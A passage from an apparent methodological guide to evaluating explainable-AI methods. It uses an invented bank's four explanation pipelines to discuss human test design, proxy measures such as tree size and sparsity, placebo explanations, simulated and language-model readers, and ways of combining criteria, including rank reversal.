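Researchers can check how long people spent, whichever limit they choose. In Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, the four groups took between 1,416 and 1,516 seconds on average and did not differ significantly, so large differences in total effort are unlikely to explain the results.

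Training can bias a comparison when people who fail it are excluded. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations, and kept 340. This screening ensures that participants understand the task, but if a style is so confusing that half of its readers fail, the rest may be unusually able, which would make the style look better than it is. The bank should report how many officers fail the screening in each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

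When explanations are graphical, researchers have to decide how far to go in making a complex one readable. Kim and colleagues shortened the tree display in their image study, which made the test feasible. Colin and colleagues object to this kind of adaptation because complexity is part of the explanation, and removing it makes the comparison unfair. Their objection is convincing if users would later see the full explanation. If the bank would also give its officers the shortened version, testing that version is fair.

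Ma and colleagues use the same bar chart for six explainers, all of which produce feature scores. Where styles can't share a format, the bank can keep the design effort equal by giving each display the same number of hours and one round of testing with a few officers. Ma and colleagues also propose a checklist for documenting human studies, in which researchers list the interface designs they considered but did not use. This would let readers see whether one style was revised much more than another.

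### A crossed test procedure

A crossed test combines every explanation style with every question type. The bank could run it as follows:

1. Find out what officers use explanations for, and set the weight of each question type accordingly.
2. Write the questions from the models' behaviour before anyone on the question-writing team sees an explanation. The team draws applicants at random, changes randomly chosen features and runs each model on the results. It then selects questions so that half of the changes reverse the decision.
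3. Assign each officer at random to one pipeline or comparison group, and give everyone all the question types.
4. Include a group without explanations for each model, and a group with a placebo, such as a SHAP chart that belongs to a different applicant.
5. Record the weights, questions and planned analysis before collecting data.

Writing the questions first keeps the team from building them around a display. Choosing the changes at random also keeps the mix of features independent of the counterfactuals in D. Every group should see the same applicants and changes, but each group's correct answers have to come from the model it is tested on.

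This plan requires eight groups: one for each of the four pipelines with an explanation, three without explanations and one with the placebo. At 55 officers per group, the test needs 440 officers. Adding another question type, such as error spotting, would lengthen each session but not require more groups.

The weights should reflect how often each task occurs and how important it is. Suppose officers used explanations 500 times in a month: 300 times to tell applicants what they could change, 100 times to name the main reason for a decision and 100 times to anticipate a decision. If every use is equally important, the counterfactual questions get 60% of the weight and the other two types get 20% each. The table shows how much the results depend on the weights.

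| Weights: forward / counterfactual / feature (invented) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73.3 | **74.3** | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | **78.0** | 75.0 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 64.2 | **75.2** |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | 67.5 | 79.7 | **82.7** | 59.1 |

Every pipeline comes first under one of these sets of weights, so anyone who chose the weights after seeing the scores could produce almost any result.

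The analysis should include the interaction between style and question type, which is the part of a score that the averages don't account for:

score = overall average + effect of the style + effect of the question type + interaction

In the invented results, the overall average is 71.7%. D's average is 3.0 points lower and the average for counterfactual questions is 2.9 points lower, so without an interaction D would score 65.8% on those questions. D actually scores 85%, so the interaction is about 19 points. The interaction is about 17 points for C on the feature questions and about 10 for A on forward simulation. These interactions are larger than the differences between the pipelines' averages, which are all less than 6 points, so ranking the pipelines by average summarizes these results poorly.

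With real data, the bank would fit a mixed-effects model, which accounts for the tendency of answers from the same officer to be alike. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used one with an interaction between the explanation style and whether the explanation was visible. Without that interaction, their analysis would not have shown that hiding the explanation lowered accuracy for trees but not for weights.

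### Whether a neutral test exists

This procedure only moves the bias, because somebody still has to decide which question types to include, what counts as an important feature and how to weight the results. Liao and colleagues describe the usual criteria for explanations as value-laden choices. They also point out that simulation tests don't measure whether an explanation communicates the model's uncertainty, which matters to an officer who has to decide when to rely on the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that neither rules nor weights were always better in earlier comparisons, and that the results varied with the task and the data.

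One response is to report results for each task instead of a single score. Kenny and colleagues rank explanations separately for five purposes, including improving a model, teaching people and recommending actions. Each ranking includes a control without an explanation. The measures also differ by purpose. For recommendations, such as advice to a rejected applicant, the measure combines whether people follow the advice with how much they benefit if they do. A counterfactual that requires an unrealistic cut in debts could therefore score badly even if everyone understands it.

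If researchers report results separately for each task, they don't have to choose weights, because readers can weight the scores themselves. Separate results also show when one style is worse than another on every task and would therefore score lower under any weighting. But they don't correct for questions that favour one style within a task, such as the counterfactual questions about a single feature. To avoid that bias, researchers still have to base the questions on the model's behaviour.

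The bank has to choose one pipeline, so it needs to combine the separate results. None of its four pipelines is worse than another on all three question types, so the choice depends on how the bank weights those types. If it sets the weights at 20, 60 and 20 based on its officers' work, D leads A by 3.2 points. With groups of 55, a lead that small could easily be due to chance. The test would support keeping both as candidates and choosing between them on accuracy and processing time.

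## Substitutes for human tests and the styles they favour

The bank's crossed test would require 440 loan officers. Most researchers can't recruit that many people, so they usually measure a proxy instead. Some proxies, such as the number of questions in a tree, need only a computer. Others, such as ratings of how clear an explanation seems, still involve people but require less of them. The choice of proxy, like the choice of questions, can determine which explanation style scores best.

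### Counting the parts of a model

Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have at least two of three warning signs: debts above 40% of income, a missed payment in the past two years, and less than two years in the same job. The table shows this policy in four formats.

| Format | The policy written out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Ask about debts, then about missed payments. Two yeses mean refuse and two noes mean approve. Otherwise, ask about the job and refuse if it is new. | 5 questions, 6 leaves (end points) |
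| Rule list | High debts and a missed payment: refuse. Otherwise, high debts and a new job: refuse. Otherwise, a missed payment and a new job: refuse. Otherwise, approve. | 4 rules, 6 conditions |
| Decision table | One row for each combination of the three signs, with the decision at the end | 8 rows, 32 cells |
| Point score | One point for each sign; refuse at two points or more | 3 weights, 1 limit |

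All four formats give every applicant the same decision, but their sizes are counted in leaves, conditions, cells and weights, which can't be converted into one another. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people did best with decision tables, even though the decision table would look most complex and the point score simplest if the bank compared only the counts.

The smallest format also depends on the policy. Suppose the bank instead refused applicants with high debts if they had missed a payment, and those with lower debts if their job was new. A tree would need only three questions, but no point score could express this policy, because a missed payment would matter only for applicants with high debts.

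*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure called CREP to make trees and rule lists comparable. It estimates how many conditions a reader has to go through for an average case:

CREP = Σ (conditions read to reach rule *r*) × (share of cases that rule *r* decides)

The reader of a tree goes through only the conditions on one path, but the reader of a rule list has to rule out all the earlier rules first, so their conditions count too. If the eight combinations of warning signs are equally common, CREP is 2.5 for the invented tree and 4.75 for the rule list. The list has fewer rules than the tree has leaves, but its reader goes through almost twice as many conditions on average. In tests on ten datasets, a method that produces rule lists also had the fewest rules overall but a high CREP.

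CREP improves on counting rules, but it makes an assumption about how people read. Someone who skips to the next rule as soon as one condition fails would check about 3.4 conditions in the invented list, not 4.75. The evidence for CREP consists of example rules, with no test on people.

Within a single format, size is a much better guide. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, had 69 people answer 98 questions about small decision trees and rate how hard 11 of the trees were to understand. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the total number of nodes and 0.57 with the depth of the tree. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, and the team warns against applying the results to much larger ones.

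However, ratings of a whole tree don't show how hard it is to use for a particular question. Response times depended most on how far down the tree people had to go to find the answer. When they classified a case, greater depth made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, but not less accurate. The number of leaves had more influence when people had to search the whole tree for unusual cases. A bank that wants its officers to explain single decisions could therefore accept a fairly large tree, as long as most applications reach a decision near the top.

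The way a tree was displayed also affected how easy participants found it to understand. They compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant equally easy. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92 points, and a graphical tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points. The format therefore made at least as much difference as six extra leaves, but a leaf count doesn't measure it.

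Piltaver and colleagues credit the idea of studying depth to a review by Freitas, who had objected to using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. They also warn that an algorithm that only minimises size may produce models too simple to be accurate or understandable.

### Whether people find short rules more convincing

*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested whether people tend to prefer short rules, as they would if small models were always easier to accept. The test was part of five experiments with 390 people and 2,958 judgments. Participants saw pairs of rules, usually a short one and a long one, and chose the more plausible. Both rules in a pair applied to roughly the same number of cases. For example, one learned rule identifies poisonous mushrooms by their foul smell alone, while another uses five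 features, including veil colour and gill spacing.

The main test of length used 1,002 of the judgments. The table shows the rank correlation between length and preference, where a positive number means people preferred longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | Yes |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | Yes |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | No |
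| Films | −0.01 | No |

Shorter rules had no advantage in any of the four subjects. Part of the preference for longer rules may come from a misunderstanding of "and". In everyday speech, inviting "friends and colleagues" means inviting both groups, so an extra condition can seem to widen a rule when it narrows it. In a second experiment, the team screened out people who misunderstood this. The preference disappeared for cities and fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. The screening also removed far more people than before (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways.

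Familiarity with the subject may also affect the preference. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which students found larger models more comprehensible for employment data, which they knew something about, but less comprehensible for contact lens data. In another early study, medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every feature. Experienced loan officers might react the same way if an applicant were refused after only two tests in a decision tree.

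None of this shows that people understand long rules better. The team defines a comprehensible model as one that people apply with few mistakes, and treats plausibility as a separate property. The foul-smell rule is surely easier to apply than the one with five conditions, even if it is less convincing. It is therefore a poor substitute for human tests to use size to judge whether people will accept a rule, or plausibility to judge whether they understand it.

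People can also find a rule plausible when the evidence for it is weak. In one experiment, participants saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and another for 29 of 55 (53%). Across the 32 pairs of rules, participants tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, but the number of films it applied to made no significant difference.

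### Counting the steps needed to run a model

The number of steps needed to work out a prediction can be used to measure more than one kind of model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. At each question in a decision tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. It performs two more operations at the leaf, so an answer *d* questions down takes 3*d* + 2 operations. That gives 17 operations for five questions and 32 for ten.

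The team then asked 1,000 people to run small models by hand. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with three hidden units, all trained on artificial data. Participants who had a logistic regression or a network filled in a form that laid out the arithmetic. Everyone then had to say what the model would do if one input changed, without blanks for a new calculation.

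People were slower and less accurate when the model needed more operations, and they did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks. As a proxy, operation counts therefore have some support from human tests across three kinds of model, which node counts lack. But even a tiny neural network needs many more operations than a shallow tree, so part of the trend could reflect the kind of model rather than the number of operations.

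The total also treats all operations as equally hard, so comparing 45 with 40 counts the same as multiplying 147 by −0.26. This probably makes models based on arithmetic look easier than they are.

A larger problem for the bank is that the count covers only models that people can run. A SHAP chart, a counterfactual or a set of similar applicants doesn't contain the instructions for calculating a new prediction. If the bank measured understandability by counting operations, it would have to leave these styles out or give them an arbitrary score. It could count the operations of the boosted trees, but then SHAP and counterfactuals would receive the same score as giving no explanation.

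### Sparsity and faithfulness

An explanation is sparse if a few features have most of the importance. A common measure adds up the sizes of the feature scores, ignoring their signs, and divides by the square root of the sum of their squares:

sparsity ratio = Σ|φᵢ| / √(Σφᵢ²)

A lower ratio means a sparser explanation. For the refused applicant in the earlier example, the SHAP scores were +22, +15, +8 and −3, so the ratio is 48 / 28.0 = 1.72. With four features, the ratio can range from 1, when one feature has all the importance, to 2, when all four are equally important.

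This favours explainers that leave things out, as LIME's results in the benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues showed. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's debts would get a perfect ratio of 1 if the bank treated the change as a single score, even though it omits the missed payments.

Faithfulness scores instead favour interpretable models, which get the maximum score no matter how hard they are to read. Scores from deletion or insertion tests also favour explainers that happen to use the same replacement values as the test.

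Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether such measures predict how people respond to explanations. They compared eight variants of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw a model's risk score with a bar chart and short written reasons, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The explanations differed only in the variant used, and some cases had no explanation.

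The table shows four of the variants. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and those for confidence are relative to no explanation. A value above 1 means that higher ratings were more likely.

| Variant | What replaces missing features | Result on automatic measures | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | Best on deletion | 0.57 | 1.20 |
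| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with particular model outputs | Best on insertion and sparsity | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | Among the lowest on insertion | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | Least sparse | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Two variants shared the best scores on deletion, insertion and sparsity, but both were significantly more confusing than average. The clearest variant scored near the bottom on insertion, and the least sparse one raised confidence the most. When the team analysed individual cases, they found that none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

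No variant significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but several made people more confident, which could encourage them to follow the model when it is wrong. The accuracy estimates were fairly imprecise, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible.

The audit is strong evidence that a bank can't use sparsity to predict which chart its officers will find clear. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because participants rated clarity but didn't have to predict the model's output. The results of Baer and colleagues suggest that the bank can still use faithfulness to reject bad explainers.

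### Ratings of satisfaction and clarity

Asking people to rate an explanation is quick, and the same question works for every style. But people can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compares what it calls actionable explanations with placebic ones, which sound like explanations but only restate what the reader already knows.

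The 189 participants chose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security benefits. They practised on ten cases, learning the right answer after each, then took a test of ten more. One group received only the answers. The actionable group also learned the reason, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should wait because the monthly payments will be higher. The placebic group received explanations that added nothing to the answer, such as that waiting until 70 produces the most benefits in the long run.

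| Explanations during practice | People | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 63 | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 63 | 2.52 years |

People with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those with placebic ones. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = .073), although they earned significantly higher bonuses than that group, and the bonuses depended on the same answers. Yet both groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

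Whether people's ratings were related to their errors depended on the wording of the question. Satisfaction with the agent was unrelated to errors, but people who felt the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who said the explanations had helped them (−0.32). However, people gave these ratings after the test, in which they had seen the size of each error, so they may have been judging their own results rather than the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues found that ratings were more closely related to performance than to the type of explanation.

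The placebo explanations were fluent sentences, which suggests that satisfaction ratings could favour free text over charts and tables whatever the text contains. A benchmark that has to rely on ratings should at least include a placebo in each style. If people rate the placebo as highly as the real explanation, their ratings don't measure the explanation's content.

People can also give an explanation a good rating and misread it. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested four explanations of models that predict the risk of disease:

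- feature importance, a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall
- a decision surface, a coloured plot that shows how the prediction for one patient changes with two of the features
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, either a decision tree or the formula of a logistic regression

For each explanation, the 200 participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation shows, and the other about something it leaves open. For instance, a chart of feature importance doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the correct answer to a statement about the direction is "impossible to infer".

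For statements about what the explanation shows, 85% of answers were correct with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. People also rated the decision surface and feature importance as the easiest to understand, so a benchmark based only on these two measures would favour one of those methods.

People did much worse on questions that the explanations leave open. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% of their answers were correct, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. They did significantly worse with the other three explanations. With feature importance and with the model itself, people who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

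Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to misread. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, but people found the model itself hard to understand and still over-read it about as often as the decision surface and feature importance. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. It is safer to conclude that people over-read all four styles and that clarity ratings don't detect this. In its own test, the bank could include a few questions whose right answer is "the explanation doesn't show this".

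People can rate explanations as helpful even when they perform worse with them. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a document-matching experiment modelled on finding reviewers for a scientific paper. Most people who saw highlights from standard explainers thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight the one detail that distinguished the right document from the others. Highlighting passages that were similar in both documents worked better, although this doesn't explain the model.

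### Predicting the model instead of making decisions

Forward simulation directly tests whether people can predict a model's output, but it is only a proxy for whether an explanation helps them make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both prediction and decision-making with the same material.

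Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. A mistake could be visible in either, for example if the AI listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

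In the prediction task, people had to say what the AI would decide. In the decision task, they saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the similar meals, while those who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the list of ingredients. People in the decision task were better at recognising the AI's errors with the similar meals, even though they preferred the list.

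Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it to save effort. This is plausible, but participants in the prediction task also saw the true fat content, so they didn't need to work it out. That difference could account for some of the change in preference.

Watching people more closely may not solve the problem. In a third study, the team asked participants to think aloud while they made decisions, and found that speaking may have made them think harder than usual.

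Forward simulation remains useful if the loan officers need to tell applicants what the model is likely to do. If they approve or refuse loans, the bank also needs to test those decisions.

### Simulated readers

A computer can also take the test in place of people. Chen and Talwalkar describe SimEvals (simulated user evaluations), in which the researcher trains a separate machine-learning model on the information a participant would see and measures how well it does the participant's task.

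For the invented bank, it would work as follows:

1. Collect several thousand past applications whose outcomes are known.
2. For each one, record what an officer would see: the applicant's details, the boosted trees' risk estimate and the explanation.
3. Train a simulated reader to predict from this information whether the applicant defaulted.
4. Test it on new applications, and compare its accuracy with that of a simulated reader trained without explanations.

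To imitate forward simulation, the bank would replace the true outcome with the boosted trees' decision and remove the risk estimate. It would also have to prevent label leakage as it would with people, by testing the simulated reader on applications without explanations.

When the developers tried the method on fraud detection, the results agreed with an earlier study in which standard explainers hadn't improved human analysts' decisions. That is encouraging, but a simulated reader that didn't benefit from any explanation would have produced the same result. A more demanding check would use explanations that are known to help people to different degrees.

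Chen and Talwalkar recommend SimEvals only for choosing which explanations to test on people, because the simulated reader isn't designed to imitate human decision-making. It receives a SHAP chart as 20 numbers and can use all of them, whereas a person may get tired or be confused by the chart's colours and layout. The method therefore probably favours dense numerical explanations over simple ones. Results also depend on the amount of training data, because with enough applications the simulated reader may learn the pattern from the applicants' details alone, which would make the explanation seem useless.

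A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a simulated reader can't extract anything useful from an explanation, officers will probably struggle too, unless they can interpret it with knowledge the simulated reader lacks. A good result shows that the explanation contains useful information, but officers may still not find it.

A language model can take the test without special training. The researcher gives it the explanations and the same questions that people would answer. With public loan datasets, the researcher should rename the features, as Kenny and colleagues did, because a language model that has seen the data in training would score well without an explanation.

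Language models may also favour text. Piltaver's participants found trees in plain text much harder to understand than graphical ones, but a language model may process the text version more easily, which would reverse the human ranking. The bank can check for this by giving both displays to a few officers and to the language model, and comparing how the officers' scores and the model's scores differ between the two displays.

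An overall match between language models and people isn't enough, because the models can still be wrong about one style. The next table compares the officers' simulation gains from the crossed test with a language model's.

| Pipeline (invented) | Gain for loan officers | Gain for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A: tree | 23 points | 24 points |
| B: EBM curves | 14 | 12 |
| C: SHAP chart | 6 | 21 |
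| D: counterfactuals | 4 | 5 |

The language model's scores are within two points of the officers' for three of the pipelines, but its score for the SHAP chart is 15 points too high, which moves the chart from third place to second. This could be because the model can compare the numbers in many charts at once, while officers remember only a few. The bank could use this model to compare versions of the tree, but not to compare the tree with the SHAP chart.

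Asking a language model to rate an explanation's clarity is a weaker substitute than having it take the test. Human ratings failed to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, so a model that imitated those ratings well would fail too.

### Calibrating a proxy on people

A proxy needs little supporting evidence when the comparison is narrow. If one tree is a copy of another with some branches removed, and both are displayed the same way, the smaller one is almost certainly no harder to read. For larger differences, the bank should first calibrate the proxy by measuring how it relates to people's results.

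Suppose the bank expects to choose among many trees in the coming years and wants to predict how understandable each one is from its number of leaves. It tests four trees, each on a separate group of officers.

| Leaves (invented) | Forward simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 89% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 12 | 80% |
| 16 | 76% |

The straight line that fits these results best is:

accuracy = 93.5 − 1.1 × leaves

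The line predicts 82.5% for a tree with 10 leaves. The bank should test a tree of that size on new officers before relying on this prediction, because a line can fit the results it came from and still predict badly. It should also measure a baseline for each tree, because part of the 1.1 points per leaf may come from small trees being easier to guess.

The formula is valid only within the range the bank tested. For 40 leaves it gives 49.5%, which is worse than guessing between two equally common answers. It also doesn't transfer to another explanation style. If the bank counted each of the EBM's 20 curves as a leaf, the formula would predict 71.5%, while officers scored 76%. There is no reason to expect a curve and a leaf to be equally hard to read.

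The bank would need a new calibration if it redesigned the display, hired less experienced officers or gave them a different task. The work by Piltaver and colleagues suggests that the average number of questions an applicant passes through is a better proxy for officers who explain single decisions. The bank could calculate both measures for its test trees and keep the one that predicts new results more accurately.

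Calibrating a proxy across styles is much harder, because it takes many displays as well as many people. With only four pipelines, a proxy unrelated to understanding would still rank them correctly one time in 24, and with three, one time in six. A convincing calibration would need several versions of each style, and would have to show that the proxy correctly measures differences between styles as well as within them.

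At 55 officers per tree, testing the four trees would take 220 officers, half as many as the full crossed test. If the bank only had to choose between two trees, testing both directly would take fewer officers, 110. Calibration is worthwhile when the bank has to compare dozens of trees, for example each time it retrains the model.

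## Combining the three results into a decision

The invented bank now has a result for each pipeline on each criterion. Accuracy comes from the 1,000 test applications, and understanding is the unweighted average across the three question types in the crossed test. Time is the total for 10,000 explanations.

| Pipeline (invented) | Accuracy | Understanding | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shallow tree | 81% | 73.3% | 0.1 s |
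| B: EBM | 86% | 74.3% | 40 s |
| C: boosted trees with SHAP | 87% | 70.3% | 705 s |
| D: boosted trees with counterfactuals | 87% | 68.7% | 20,005 s |

No pipeline is best on all three criteria, so the bank needs a rule for combining the results. It could use thresholds, the Pareto front, a weighted sum or average ranks. These rules differ mainly in how far they let a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another.

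### Thresholds and the Pareto front

A threshold removes every method that misses a minimum requirement. If the bank requires an accuracy of at least 85% and an average wait of at most one second per explanation, A fails on accuracy and D on waiting time, which leaves B and C. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) describes decision software that can apply such a filter before scoring the remaining options.

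A threshold rules out any method that misses it, however well the method does on other measures, and gives no credit for exceeding it. This is reasonable for processing time in a payment system that has to respond within milliseconds, but less so for accuracy. An accuracy threshold of 86.5% would rule out B for falling short by five correct decisions in 1,000, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The bank should therefore use thresholds only for real limits, and set them before it sees the results.

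The Pareto front can be found without setting limits. One pipeline dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. C dominates D because it is equally accurate, better understood and faster. A, B and C form the front because nothing dominates them. A is the fastest, B is the best understood, and C is more accurate than A or B.

To find the front, the bank only needs to know which direction is better on each criterion. The front doesn't change if the bank converts seconds into hours or logarithms, but it can change if the bank measures something else. If only counterfactual questions count, the understanding scores are 70, 65, 55 and 85, D becomes the best understood, and all four pipelines are on the front. Similarly, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the front of accuracy and dollar cost in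 one benchmark, but on the front of accuracy and amount of text processed in three.

The Pareto front often leaves several candidates. It also ignores the size of differences, so C stays on it for being one percentage point more accurate than B. With many criteria, hardly any method dominates another. Belaid and colleagues first defined dominance over every functional test separately, but this made even two explainers hard to compare, so they used an average score instead. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) offers a compromise for comparisons over many datasets. Its rule can rank more pairs than a Pareto analysis, includes a statistical test, and leaves a pair unranked when the evidence is too weak.

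### Weighted sums and rank reversal

A weighted sum always produces a full ranking, but the bank first has to put percentages and seconds on a common scale. The usual method gives the worst pipeline 0 and the best 1 on each criterion:

rescaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

The table shows the rescaled values and their equally weighted averages. The last two columns give the averages recalculated first with the logarithm of time, then with time in seconds but without D.

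| Pipeline (invented) | Accuracy | Understanding | Time | Average | Average with log time | Average without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |

C beats A in the first calculation and loses to A in the other two. With time in seconds, D is so slow that A and C look almost equally fast, and A leads C by only 0.04 on time. Using the logarithm raises that lead to 0.73 because it treats every tenfold increase as equally important. This is hard to justify here, since an increase from 0.1 seconds to 1 second for the whole job counts as much as an increase from 1,000 seconds to 10,000.

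Removing D reverses the order of A and C for a different reason. C becomes the slowest pipeline, so its time score falls from 0.96 to 0, although it takes as long as before. C also becomes the least understood, and A's lead on understanding grows from 0.53 to 0.75. The weights are still equal, but one percentage point of accuracy is now worth as much as two minutes of computing time, compared with 56 minutes when D was included.

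Decision researchers call this rank reversal. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), its systematic study began when Belton and Gear showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the others in a popular decision method. Removing dominated options is a standard first step, but in the bank's case it causes the reversal.

Cabral and colleagues tested 27 combinations of published decision methods and datasets. When they made an inferior option slightly worse, the best option stayed first in 96.3% of the combinations. When they rebuilt the whole ranking from comparisons of two options at a time, 48.1% gave inconsistent results. The top place therefore seems much more reliable than the order below it, and B comes first in all three of the bank's calculations. Cabral and colleagues also report that some regard ranking reversals as faults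 in the method, while others argue that there is no true ranking for a method to find.

Rank reversal is also a concern when ranking explainers. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) compared ways of combining quality metrics for explainers such as LIME and SHAP. They preferred the weighted sum and TOPSIS, which ranks options by their closeness to an ideal one. Cabral and colleagues list TOPSIS among the methods in which researchers have found rank reversal.

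The remedy is to fix the ends of each scale without reference to the methods being compared. *PEJWAK* (2026), which introduces a scoring method of that name, proves that its scores then stay the same when other options come or go. The bank could use these limits:

- For accuracy, 0 is the 80% that approving everybody would achieve, and 1 is 100%.
- For understanding, 0 is the 50.7% that officers average without an explanation, and 1 is 100%.
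- For time, 0 is an eight-hour night and 1 is no time at all.

The averages are then 0.50 for A, 0.59 for B, 0.57 for C and 0.34 for D, and removing D changes none of the others. B's lead over C is now very small. Setting the limits still involves judgment, but readers can see that judgment and disagree with it.

### Average ranks

Averaging ranks does not require a common scale. The bank ranks the pipelines on each criterion, with C and D sharing a rank of 1.5 for accuracy, and averages the three ranks. B comes first with 2.0, followed by A with 2.33, C with 2.5 and D with 3.17.

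Ranking suits measures such as clarity ratings, where the order may be meaningful but the distances between scores are not. It also treats every step in rank as equal, so B's lead of one percentage point over A in understanding counts as much as C's lead of more than five hours over D in time.

Ranks don't prevent reversals either. Suppose the bank drops D and adds three versions of C that are slightly less accurate, slower and harder to understand than C, but still more accurate than B. The average ranks become 3.0 for A, 2.67 for B and 2.33 for C, so C goes from last of the original three to first. The added versions push A and B down on accuracy without affecting C. A developer could exploit this by entering several weaker versions of a favoured method.

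*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in real results for language models. On a set of school history questions, the researchers averaged the ranks of 15 models for accuracy, time and output length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, it lowered only Claude-3-Opus's rank for time. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects tested.

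A majority vote avoids this problem by comparing two methods at a time and choosing the one that wins on more criteria. But the results can form a cycle. On logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem, a classic result about voting, shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless it lets a single criterion decide everything.

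Real results may not take every possible form, which can rule out circular rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that circles can't occur if the methods can be placed in a line so that scores on each criterion have one peak and get steadily worse on both sides. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined. The bank's pipelines meet the condition in the order A, B, C, D, with time best at A, understanding at B, and accuracy at C and D. The majority vote therefore gives a consistent ranking of B, A, C, D, although it ignores how large each win is.

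Statistical tests based on average ranks, such as the Nemenyi test described earlier, have the same weakness as the ranks. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that whether two methods differ significantly can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. They recommend tests that use only the two methods' results, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the sizes of the differences between them across datasets.

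Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, followed this advice in a benchmark of 13 explainers for models that read documents such as forms and receipts. They used 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models. For each metric, they averaged the scores within a dataset, ranked the explainers for each pairing of dataset and model, and averaged those ranks. They then applied a Friedman test and, after it, Wilcoxon tests on pairs of explainers, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Many differences in rank were not significant.

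They also reported separate rankings for faithfulness, complexity, robustness and basic mathematical properties. Nine of the 17 metrics measure faithfulness and only two measure robustness, so a single average over all the metrics would have given faithfulness more than half the weight without anyone choosing that weighting.

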